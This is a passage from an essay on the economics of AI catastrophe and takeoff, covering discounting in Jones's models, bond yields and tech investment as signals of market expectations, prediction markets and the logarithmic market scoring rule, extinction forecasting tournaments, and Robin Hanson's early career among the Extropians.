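The other disputed input is how much weight to give future welfare. In Jones's second model, welfare a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as welfare today. With γ at 2 and no medical gains, lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.1% would cut the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 0.7%. But if AI also halves mortality, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk. In one of Jones's examples it is 91%, because lower mortality reduces the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05% and makes the future eleven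 times as valuable. Few people would accept that gamble, and the figure is so high because the model divides by a discount rate close to zero.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, because if only a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could have children and rebuild.

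A government can justify spending on safety without settling how much extinction risk to accept for growth. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think a democracy can't base its policy on the interests of all future people, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

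The harder problem is that no benevolent planner will make the decision. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a post that extends Jones's paper, assumes that society can make decisions about AI collectively and calls this "a big if". Developers keep much of the profit and bear almost none of the risk they impose on others. In Jones's first model with a yearly risk of 2%, society should never run the AI. But someone who starts with an average income and expects it to grow 20% a year instead of 10% would want to run it for twenty years, exposing everyone to a one-in-three chance of extinction.

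Wealth should instead make developers more cautious. When γ is 2, a person who consumes twice the American average would refuse to start even at a yearly risk of 1%, while someone who consumes half the average would accept up to 4%. Yet Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of leading AI companies have put the chance of doom at roughly 10% to 25% and keep building. They suspect that these executives are unusually willing to gamble, or feel that competition forces them to. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead may think that stopping alone would do little to reduce the risk.

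Jones calls the externalities "huge" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax would make developers pay for some of the danger, but if only one country imposed it, development could move elsewhere. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, risk can eventually fall because richer societies choose more safety. They can do that only if they control the companies and governments racing to build AI.

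## Asset prices and investment as evidence of what markets expect

Economists who model extinction risk take its probability mostly from surveys, whose respondents lose no money if they are wrong. Investors do, so several economists have looked in financial markets for signs that people expect an AI takeoff. They have studied interest rates, share prices and the spending of the largest technology firms.

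### Why interest rates should rise before a takeoff

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. They argued that people who expect to be very rich soon have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) goes up. The standard formula is

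real interest rate = ρ + δ + γ × g

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, as in Jones's models. With ρ at 1% and γ at one, the formula gives:

| What people expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 31% |
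| 2% growth, 10% extinction risk a year | 13% |

Actual rates were far below those in the last two rows. The American thirty-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within thirty to fifty years, or investors are badly wrong and anyone who bets on higher rates can profit. They estimated that such bets could earn $1 trillion or more in the Treasury market alone.

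Their academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (November 2023), concludes more cautiously that monitoring real rates is "a promising framework for forecasting AI timelines". In early 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* still presented the argument as a forecast that, if we believe the markets, AGI is not coming for some time.

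The question came from the debate over AI timelines, as did the venue where the paper first appeared. The paper uses textbook economics, and the authors thank a fund at MIT and the Institute for Humane Studies for financial support.

### How well the formula fits

Earlier studies had found only a weak link between real interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues thought this was because expected inflation is hard to estimate, so they used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Countries and years with higher real rates had faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. They found a similar link in surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries. At the end of 2022, the pattern in the bond data implied American growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade.

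The data points overlap in time, though, and no real rate in the sample was above 5%, so the step from 3% growth to 30% is an extrapolation. There are no data for extinction, and the nearest evidence is about how individuals respond to changes in their own expected lifespan. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

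The bigger difficulty is that nobody is certain about AI. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that extinction or limitless wealth will have made a bond's payment useless by the time it arrives. They will pay 20% less for the bond, and its yield rises by an amount that depends on how long they have to wait:

| Chance that the payment is useless | Added to a ten-year yield | Added to a thirty-year yield |
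|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 point | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 7 points | 2.3 points |

Low ten-year yields are therefore strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect a takeoff within ten years. Chow and colleagues stress this conclusion most, and I think it holds up. Low thirty-year yields are much weaker evidence against a one-in-five chance within thirty years. The formula also gets the ordinary level of rates wrong. It gives 3% with no AI, but the actual rate was 1.6%, so something it leaves out was lowering rates by at least 1.4 points. If that factor lowered them by 2.8 points, investors could have priced in a one-in-three chance of extinction or limitless wealth within thirty years, and the rate would still have been 1.6%.

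### Bond yields around new AI models

Changes in yields avoid the problem with using their level. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, July 2025) looked at 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading laboratories released new models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), in its latest version from July 2026, covers 30 AI release dates up to December 2025. It compares the falls in yields around these releases with what happened around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time over 30 days on either side. The paper then splits the releases using forecasts from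 Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters moved their date for general AI closer, and hardly moved around the other 13.

I'm somewhat cautious about the finding because sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so the longer windows overlap. An average trading day that year fell inside three or four of them. But the result holds when any single release is dropped, including the one four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

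The fall in yields is harder to interpret than to document. In the simplest model, it means that investors expect slower growth, or see less chance of extinction or limitless wealth. The last two have the same effect on bond prices because money would be useless in either case. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi argue almost the opposite, that yields wouldn't move unless investors took the possibility seriously.

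The simplest model gives odd numbers, however. If the whole effect came from extinction or limitless wealth, the 30 releases together would have cut the yearly chance by 2.9 points. Investors must then have started with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or nearly 60% over thirty years. That alone would have added more to the thirty-year real yield than the 1.6% it actually stood at in late 2022. Other economists have offered explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields while growth expectations rise:

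| Proposed by | Why yields fall |
|---|---|
| Caleb Maresca | The gains go to people who own risky assets, and the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer |
| Ricardo Caballero | The gains go to the wealthy, who save more of their income and need somewhere to put it |
| Howard Kung and colleagues | Faster growth improves the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer |

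In Maresca's model, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. A year earlier, Maresca (2025) found that beliefs about AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough, because households compete for wealth. The two models predict opposite changes in interest rates because they are based on different assumptions about why people save.

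Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether lower yields are bad news for AI optimists. Their explanation is the easiest of the three to check, because investors can buy insurance against an American default. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of that insurance around the releases, which counts somewhat against the explanation. None of the three explanations accounts for why yields fail to rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases weren't bad news, since the forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of half a percentage point around them.

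*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open-weight ones. No simple account based on faster or slower AI progress predicts this difference.

### What five companies' spending implies

Companies also reveal what they expect through their investment. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts and analysts' estimates put it at about $755 billion for 2026, and the authors estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027.

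They assume that a firm buys equipment until the last dollar just earns its required return. If the equipment becomes twice as productive, the firm wants twice as much of it. A quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so if the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the firms owned about $620 billion of it. The question is how much productivity must have risen to justify spending $2.45 trillion between 2024 and 2027. The answer is about 2.7-fold:

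- The firms now want 2.7 times $620 billion, or about $1.67 trillion, which means adding $1.05 trillion.
- They replace $155 billion of worn-out equipment in the first year.
- They replace about $417 billion in each of the next three years, or $1.25 trillion in all.

The result doesn't depend much on the guess for 2027. If spending stayed at the 2026 level, the same calculation would give a 2.4-fold rise.

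What happens next is less firmly based. Wachter and Wachter suppose that another jump of the same size arrives in 2029 with a 50% chance, and again in 2030:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The 2.7 comes from investment data, but the 50% is the value that expresses the most uncertainty, so the width of the range is largely an assumption. Even the top scenario adds less than 7% a year when compounded over seven years, far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%.

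For the years after 2030, they use share prices. Shares in the S&P 500 index pay dividends of about 1% of their price. Assuming investors require a return of about 8%, dividends would have to grow about 7% a year. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits, so 7% is probably too high as a forecast for the whole economy.

If managers are acting sensibly, we can infer from the spending what they believe, but not whether they are right, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. They point out that in the late 1990s telecom firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than demand required. The companies may also be in a race, with each investing as though it will be the only winner. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm, the implied rise ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle. If only one of the five wins, much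 less of the equipment will survive and GDP will gain less.

Their model also bears on Chow and colleagues' argument, because it allows low interest rates alongside a belief in fast growth if that growth is uncertain enough. In the version where AI has become the whole economy, expected growth rises by nearly four percentage points. With a γ of 3, the safe interest rate rises by only half a point, while the extra return people require on shares rises by about three points. Growth comes in rare jumps, and most years have none. A safe bond pays even in those years, when people need the money more, so they accept a low return on it.

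### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are an even less direct guide to what markets expect. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around AI model releases.

Investors may also pay high prices for AI shares as a hedge, without expecting high profits. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper whose abstract says that AI generated it, investors buy AI shares in case a singularity takes away their income. As Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out, nobody sells insurance against that loss.

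Take a share that pays $1 normally and $3 in a singularity, which has a 10% chance. Its average payment is $1.20. If the singularity would halve an investor's consumption, a dollar is worth twice as much to her then (with logarithmic utility), and she will pay

0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × 2 × $3 = $1.50

If it would instead triple her consumption, a dollar is worth a third as much to her and she will pay only $1.00. The chance of a singularity and the size of the payments are the same in both cases, but the price differs by half because she fears the singularity in the first case and looks forward to it in the second. In Wachter and Wachter's model, investors get richer when AI booms, so they demand an extra return for holding shares, while Chen's investors accept a lower return.

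### Whose expectations, and what else is in the price

A price averages investors' views in proportion to their money, so someone with a billion dollars counts as much as ten thousand people with $100,000 each. Chow and colleagues use this to answer the objection that only a small elite will benefit from AI. They argue that if the elite holds most of the wealth, its wish to spend early moves interest rates. Maresca replies that the people who set the price of safe bonds may not be the people who own the AI shares.

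Mispricing is also hard to correct. Someone who thinks investors are ignoring the risk of extinction can bet on higher interest rates, but profits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

Real rates have risen since the essay appeared, which the Stanford tracker rates as mild evidence of a transformation. By May 2026 the thirty-year real yield was 2.7%. At that yield, a bond with a single payment in thirty years costs 28% less than it did at 1.6%. If AI were the only cause, investors would have come to see a 28% chance that the payment will be useless. But large government deficits and changes in how easily investors can trade inflation-linked bonds can also raise real yields. The yield reflects all of these causes, whereas a contract that pays out only if a stated event happens would isolate expectations about AI.

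## Prediction markets and forecasting panels drawn from economics

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If traders pay 60 cents for a contract, they are in effect giving the event a 60% chance. The economist Robin Hanson has promoted these markets since 1990, and people who worry about AI have adopted the idea more eagerly than other economists have.

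### From Hayek to idea futures

The theory behind prediction markets goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in the *American Economic Review* in 1945 that no planner could collect everything people know about their own circumstances. Prices make this unnecessary, because when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without having to know why. Hayek was writing about planning, but in 1988 economists at the University of Iowa applied the same reasoning to forecasting a presidential election. They opened a small market, later called the Iowa Electronic Markets, in which a contract's payoff depended on a candidate's share of the vote.

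In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed betting markets on disputed scientific claims. He complained that academic institutions reward people for being popular instead of right. In his scheme, a bank takes a dollar and issues two coupons, one worth $1 if a claim turns out true and the other worth $1 if it turns out false. The bank runs no risk, and the first coupon's trading price is a running estimate of the chance that the claim is true. Hanson called these contracts idea futures. A funder could subsidise the market on a question it cared about without choosing which scientists or methods to support. On his page *Idea Futures*, he calls the subsidy an "information prize" because it goes to whoever first supplies information, rather than to whoever completes a task.

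The economist Edward Leamer published a similar idea before Hanson did, a "half-baked scheme" in which authors would quote odds on decidable events. Hanson says he learned of it only a few years after 1990 (*Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal*, Overcoming Bias). Hanson was not yet an economist when he wrote his 1990 paper, which lists him as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group in Palo Alto, and gives a NASA email address. He also explained his own proposal in the Extropians' magazine (Hanson, *Idea Futures*). So the version that reached AI circles came from California, though its logic is Hayek's.

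Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science!* (2015) reports that researchers had used prediction markets for elections, film revenues and company sales, but hardly ever for science. It describes one exception, a market that economists in Stockholm set up to predict which psychology findings would fail to replicate.

### The Pentagon's market and futarchy

In *Policy Markets*, Hanson proposed markets whose main purpose is to inform a decision through their prices. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for one, the Policy Analysis Market. Polk, Hanson and colleagues announced that it would open in September 2003. Reason magazine reported that it would cover the economic, civil and military prospects of eight countries, including Iran, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, and the effect of American involvement in each. The Pentagon hoped for 10,000 traders by October, at a cost of $8 million.

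The Policy Analysis Market never opened. Klarreich (2003), in *Best Guess*, blames a public-relations blunder by the developers, whose website invited participants to suggest further topics. Senators attacked the project as betting on terrorism, and by 29 July CNNfn was reporting that the Pentagon had scrapped it, according to *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, pointed to practical problems. He found five static web pages for a market that was about to go live, and couldn't tell whether the public would be allowed to trade. Hanson (2007) accurately calls it "A Thwarted Experiment" in the title of *The Policy Analysis Market*, since it produced no forecasts that anyone could check.

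Hanson's most ambitious proposal is futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose goals and betting markets are used to choose policies. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. For each proposed law, traders bet on future welfare in two markets. Bets in the first count only if the law passes, and bets in the second count only if it fails. If prices imply a welfare index of 104 in the first market and 101 in the second, the law passes and the bets in the second market are void.

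Readers of Overcoming Bias asked whether an interest group could buy a law this way. One explained that someone who would gain from the law could bid up the price in the first market. If speculators pushed the price back down, the law would fail and his bets would be void, so he would lose nothing. The reply on the blog was that speculators "collectively have far deeper pockets" than, for example, a public employees' union. That holds for a market with many rich traders, but not for one with little trading.

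A second problem matters more for AI. Market prices reflect what tends to accompany a policy, which may not be what the policy causes. If governments would restrict AI only after a serious accident, traders would expect welfare to be low in a world with restrictions because an accident would have happened there. Prices would then count against restrictions even if the restrictions would help.

### The market scoring rule

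Most questions attract few traders. If only one person wants to bet, there is no market, so she has to be paid for her opinion directly. Statisticians do this with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecaster based on the probability she gave to the actual outcome. But scoring many people separately leaves conflicting answers. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) introduces a method that works as a scoring rule when there is one trader and as a market when there are many.

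A computer sells shares in each outcome to anyone, at any time. Let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers of shares sold in two outcomes, each share paying 1 if its outcome happens. The rule fixes how much money must be in the pot:

pot = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

price of outcome 1 = e^(q₁/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

Here b is a number the sponsor chooses, and ln is the natural logarithm. A buyer pays the amount her purchase adds to the pot.

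With b at 100 and no shares sold, both prices are 50% and the sponsor has put 100 × ln 2, or about 69, into the pot. Buying 40 shares of the first outcome raises the pot to about 91, so the shares cost about 22, and the price moves to about 60%. If the outcome happens, the buyer gains 18, and if it doesn't, she loses 22. The pot always holds enough to pay the winners, so the sponsor can never lose more than the initial 69.

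Under this rule, traders also expect to gain the most by moving the price to the probability they believe. A trader who moves the price from p to r gains b × ln(r/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss. The table shows a trader who starts from a price of 50% and correctly believes the chance is 60%.

| She moves the price to | Event happens | It doesn't | Her average profit |
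|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +9.5 | −10.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | +18.2 | −22.3 | 2.0 |
| 65% | +26.2 | −35.7 | 1.5 |
| 70% | +33.6 | −51.1 | −0.2 |

A trader does best by moving the price to the probability she believes is right. If one trader moves it from 50% to 60%, a second moves it to 80%, and the event happens, the first gains 18.2 and the second 28.8. Together they gain 47, the same as one trader would have earned by moving the price straight from 50% to 80%. This is why groups cost "no more than individuals", as Hanson (2007) writes in the abstract of *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*.

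With a larger b, the sponsor risks more money to get more information. When b is 1,000, the same 40 shares move the price only to 51%, so traders need more money to shift the estimate, and the sponsor could lose up to 693. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should therefore reflect how important the question is. It adds that too few people will want to sponsor markets, because one sponsor pays for information that everyone can then get from the price.

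The logarithm matters most when questions are connected. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, far too many for ordinary markets. Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor's maximum loss on all of them is 100 × ln 1,024, or 693, which is no more than the sponsor could lose on ten separate questions. The logarithmic version also lets a trader bet that unrest in Jordan is likely if American troops leave, without changing the price of a bet that they will leave. The Policy Analysis Market and futarchy both require conditional bets like this.

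American intelligence agencies have since tried the design. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, a set of slides by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), reports that the agencies' research arm, IARPA, funded DAGGRE, a market on foreign events. It ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 300 users a month and about 100 questions at a time. Its successor, SciCast, was to cover about a thousand questions in science and technology. DAGGRE paid people to take part but not for being right, and SciCast planned to pay nothing. The slides also list Hanson's affiliation with Consensus Point, which sold prediction-market software to companies. The cryptocurrency market Gnosis adopted the rule early on, but the large commercial exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now match buyers with sellers instead.

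### Bets that nobody can collect

The AI risk community also took up the habit of putting numbers on its predictions, but mostly through other tools. Physicists created Metaculus, the forecasting site whose dates Andrews and Farboodi used. Volunteers there enter probabilities instead of trading in a market, the site combines them, and accurate forecasters earn points and a reputation. Manifold is closer to Hanson's idea because users can always trade against a formula, though the formula is not his and the currency is play money.

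Neither site can reward anyone for predicting extinction. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2050. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% still won't pay 30 cents for it, because she would be dead if it paid out. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if people survive, is worth $1 in every outcome where anyone is alive to spend the money. Traders should therefore value each contract the same whether or not they expect extinction, so the prices don't measure the risk.

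Manifold users get around this by betting on a survey result. The market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* pays out according to the median AI researcher's answer in the next large survey. In one copy of the market, the price implied a 69% chance that the median answer would be above 5%. The market can reward traders for predicting the survey's result, but the researchers surveyed have nothing at stake.

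Another way to bet on AI doom is to pay the pessimist up front. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. If money otherwise earns 2% a year after inflation, the bet is fair when the chance of doom is 35%. Because the bet is a loan, it relies on the same reasoning as the interest-rate forecasts of Chow and colleagues, and it depends on the pessimist being able to repay.

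Bets on distant questions tie up traders' money for years. Suppose everyone knows that an event won't happen within ten years, but the market prices it at 30%. Betting against it costs 70 cents and returns a dollar in ten years, or 3.6% a year. A trader who can earn 4% in a bank has no reason to correct the price unless the market pays interest on her stake. Hanson's 2003 paper addresses the related problem of how to let traders use old bets as collateral for new ones. That frees some money, but traders still won't wait until 2100 for a payout.

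### A tournament on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute asks selected people for forecasts instead. It grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. In a forecasting contest that IARPA ran from 2011, his team identified "superforecasters", mostly people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy on political questions over a year. His academic rivals in the contest included DAGGRE, and IARPA dropped them after two years. This branch of forecasting therefore owes more to psychology than to Hayek, although the economist Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed leads much of the institute's research.

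The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated in teams and revised their forecasts. The table shows the median AI forecasts, taken from a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

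| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For comparison, the Metaculus forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.9%. The tournament has no figure for economists because they were not one of its expert groups.

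Since nobody could score these answers directly, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for guessing what the other participants will say. People who guessed well gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100. Superforecasters guessed better mainly because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small group who have discussed forecasts for years, so this may reflect familiarity more than judgement.

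The forecasts have other weaknesses. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that when the institute asked the general public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. Nobody tested whether the panels' answers also depended on the format. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. In *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who had put the risk from AI at 33%, called it awkward that both groups were so far from his own estimate.

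Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that participants who were paid to argue for four months hardly changed their forecasts. The participants most worried about AI and those least worried gave similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions won't show who is right about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

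Where the panels' forecasts can be checked, AI has mostly moved faster than they expected. The tournament's superforecasters expected an AI to first reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its AI experts expected 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it comes this century.

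If forecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress, their risk estimates are probably too low as well. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume general AI by 2070. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The survey's estimate for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion was 62%.

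Question wording can distort a panel's results as easily as a market's. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would later judge progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were probabilities, then corrected this after readers objected in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. If all the members expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", they may also be sure that the majority won't, so 25% is not necessarily the probability they assign to rapid progress.

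### What economists expect for growth

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected growth forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists received $100 an hour, and the questions took about eight hours on average, much longer than a normal poll.

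Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes its economist sample as "69 leading economists", which overstates their prominence. Two came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates, and 63% had never published in one of the top five journals. The respondents were also younger and more often European than the people invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and continent.

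The survey described three scenarios for AI ability by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and writes books that could have won a Pulitzer in 2025. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate 47% and the rapid 14%. The table shows median forecasts of annual American GDP growth, in per cent.

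| | 2025–29, own view | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, own view | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The economists' median forecast for total factor productivity growth in the late 2040s is 1.5% a year, rising to 2.5% if AI progress is rapid. In the rapid case, they expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, down from about 62% now. The researchers attribute roughly half of that fall, about ten million jobs, to AI.

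The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth is low for a world in which machines outdo people at most tasks. Herbert Simon forecast about the same growth in average income in 1966, when he expected computers to be able to do anything a person could. Korinek and Suh's model gives 18% for machines that can do everything. The economists' main explanation was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did, but they also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The tasks that machines don't do better could also be weak links that hold back growth, so the forecast is close to the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti.

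The economists were much less sure about growth in the rapid case than their median forecast implies. The typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7% for the late 2040s. Pooling everyone's uncertainty gave a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4%, which is still less than half of Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity.

Karger and colleagues also separated disagreement about AI capabilities from disagreement about their economic effects. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes remained after respondents had assumed the same capabilities. This contradicts some economists, including Tom Cunningham, who had argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ about how capable AI will become. But the survey's scenarios did not specify how quickly firms would adopt AI, so the results count disagreement about adoption as disagreement about economics.

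The survey has mixed origins. Its questions about GDP, productivity and labour are ordinary macroeconomics, and the Chicago Fed published it as a working paper. But its rapid scenario describes the future that AI companies talk about. Its authors include Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the interest-rate essay, and Phil Trammell, who co-wrote the paper on existential risk and growth. Open Philanthropy, where Roodman and Davidson worked, funded it.

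## Archives, affiliations and funding: ties to the Extropians and Silicon Valley

Robin Hanson's career is unusually well documented in job histories, mailing-list posts and grant documents. According to these records, he began working on intelligent machines in Silicon Valley nine years before he started studying economics. Most other economists who write about AI formed ties to technology companies and received funding from them only after becoming economists.

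### An engineer first

As Wescott recounts in *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?* (2016), Hanson grew up in a devout Baptist family. At 12 or 13 he joined a cult that believed the end times were near, until his parents put a stop to it. In high school, physics replaced religion. As a graduate student in Chicago, he read one paper on artificial intelligence and another on hypertext publishing, and moved to Silicon Valley to work on both.

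Hanson's vita, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists his jobs in Silicon Valley. He researched machine learning at Lockheed's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1984 to 1989 and Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center from 1989 to 1993. These jobs were with a defence contractor and a government agency rather than venture-funded companies. From 1988 to 1991 he also advised Xanadu, a company trying to build a hypertext system. Wescott explains that the system's links were meant to lead readers from a claim to the evidence against it. Hanson helped set up a betting market there in 1990 and counts it among the first in any company.

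Without a doctorate, Hanson felt that nobody took his ideas seriously. At 34, with two young children, he quit his job and enrolled in a social science programme at the California Institute of Technology, which he calls a "heroic Hail Mary pass on my career". His dissertation covered product bans, informed voters, social insurance and persistent disagreement, but not growth or AI. George Mason University's *Robin D Hanson* gives its completion date as 1997, while his vita gives 1998. He held a health policy fellowship at Berkeley from 1997 to 1999, and then George Mason hired him.

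Hanson wrote for futurists throughout these years. The transhumanist magazine *Extropy* published his proposal for betting markets in 1992 and his article on uploads in 1994. In the uploads article, he argued that copied minds would drive down wages, four years before he put that argument into a growth model. He also wrote shorter pieces for the magazine, such as "Wormhole Warfare" and "Lilliputian Uploads".

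### The growth model on the Extropians list

Hanson announced the growth model on the Extropians' mailing list on 30 September 1998. In the message, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), he wrote that he had "finally" done some formal economic analysis and that it "confirms and illuminates simple intuitions". He signed the message as a health policy scholar at Berkeley's School of Public Health.

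That wording suggests that he had reached his conclusions before he built the model. This is true of wages, which in 1994 he already expected to collapse, but less true of growth. Earlier in 1998 he had argued that a single new technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth quickly, whereas the model produced growth ten times faster than before.

Yudkowsky, then 19, replied to Hanson the next day with an objection about war. He cited a paper in which Mark Gubrud argued that if machines could produce weapons automatically, rival powers would feel pressure to build up and strike first. Yudkowsky called Hanson's scenario a "Weak Singularity" and thought it improbable, but predicted that if it happened, it would probably end in "the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind". The criticism was fair, because Hanson's model leaves out war. Economists who study AI took about two more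 decades to put growth and catastrophe into the same model.

Another member of the list, Mike Lorrey, objected to the claim about wages. He imagined a workforce of half machines, earning nothing, and half people, earning $30,000 each. Average pay would be $15,000, but nobody would be poorer. Hanson replied on 2 October that his results were consistent with people getting all the consumption, or only as much per head as the machines. Lorrey's example doesn't show that wages would hold up in the model, because people in the model compete with machines for the same jobs.

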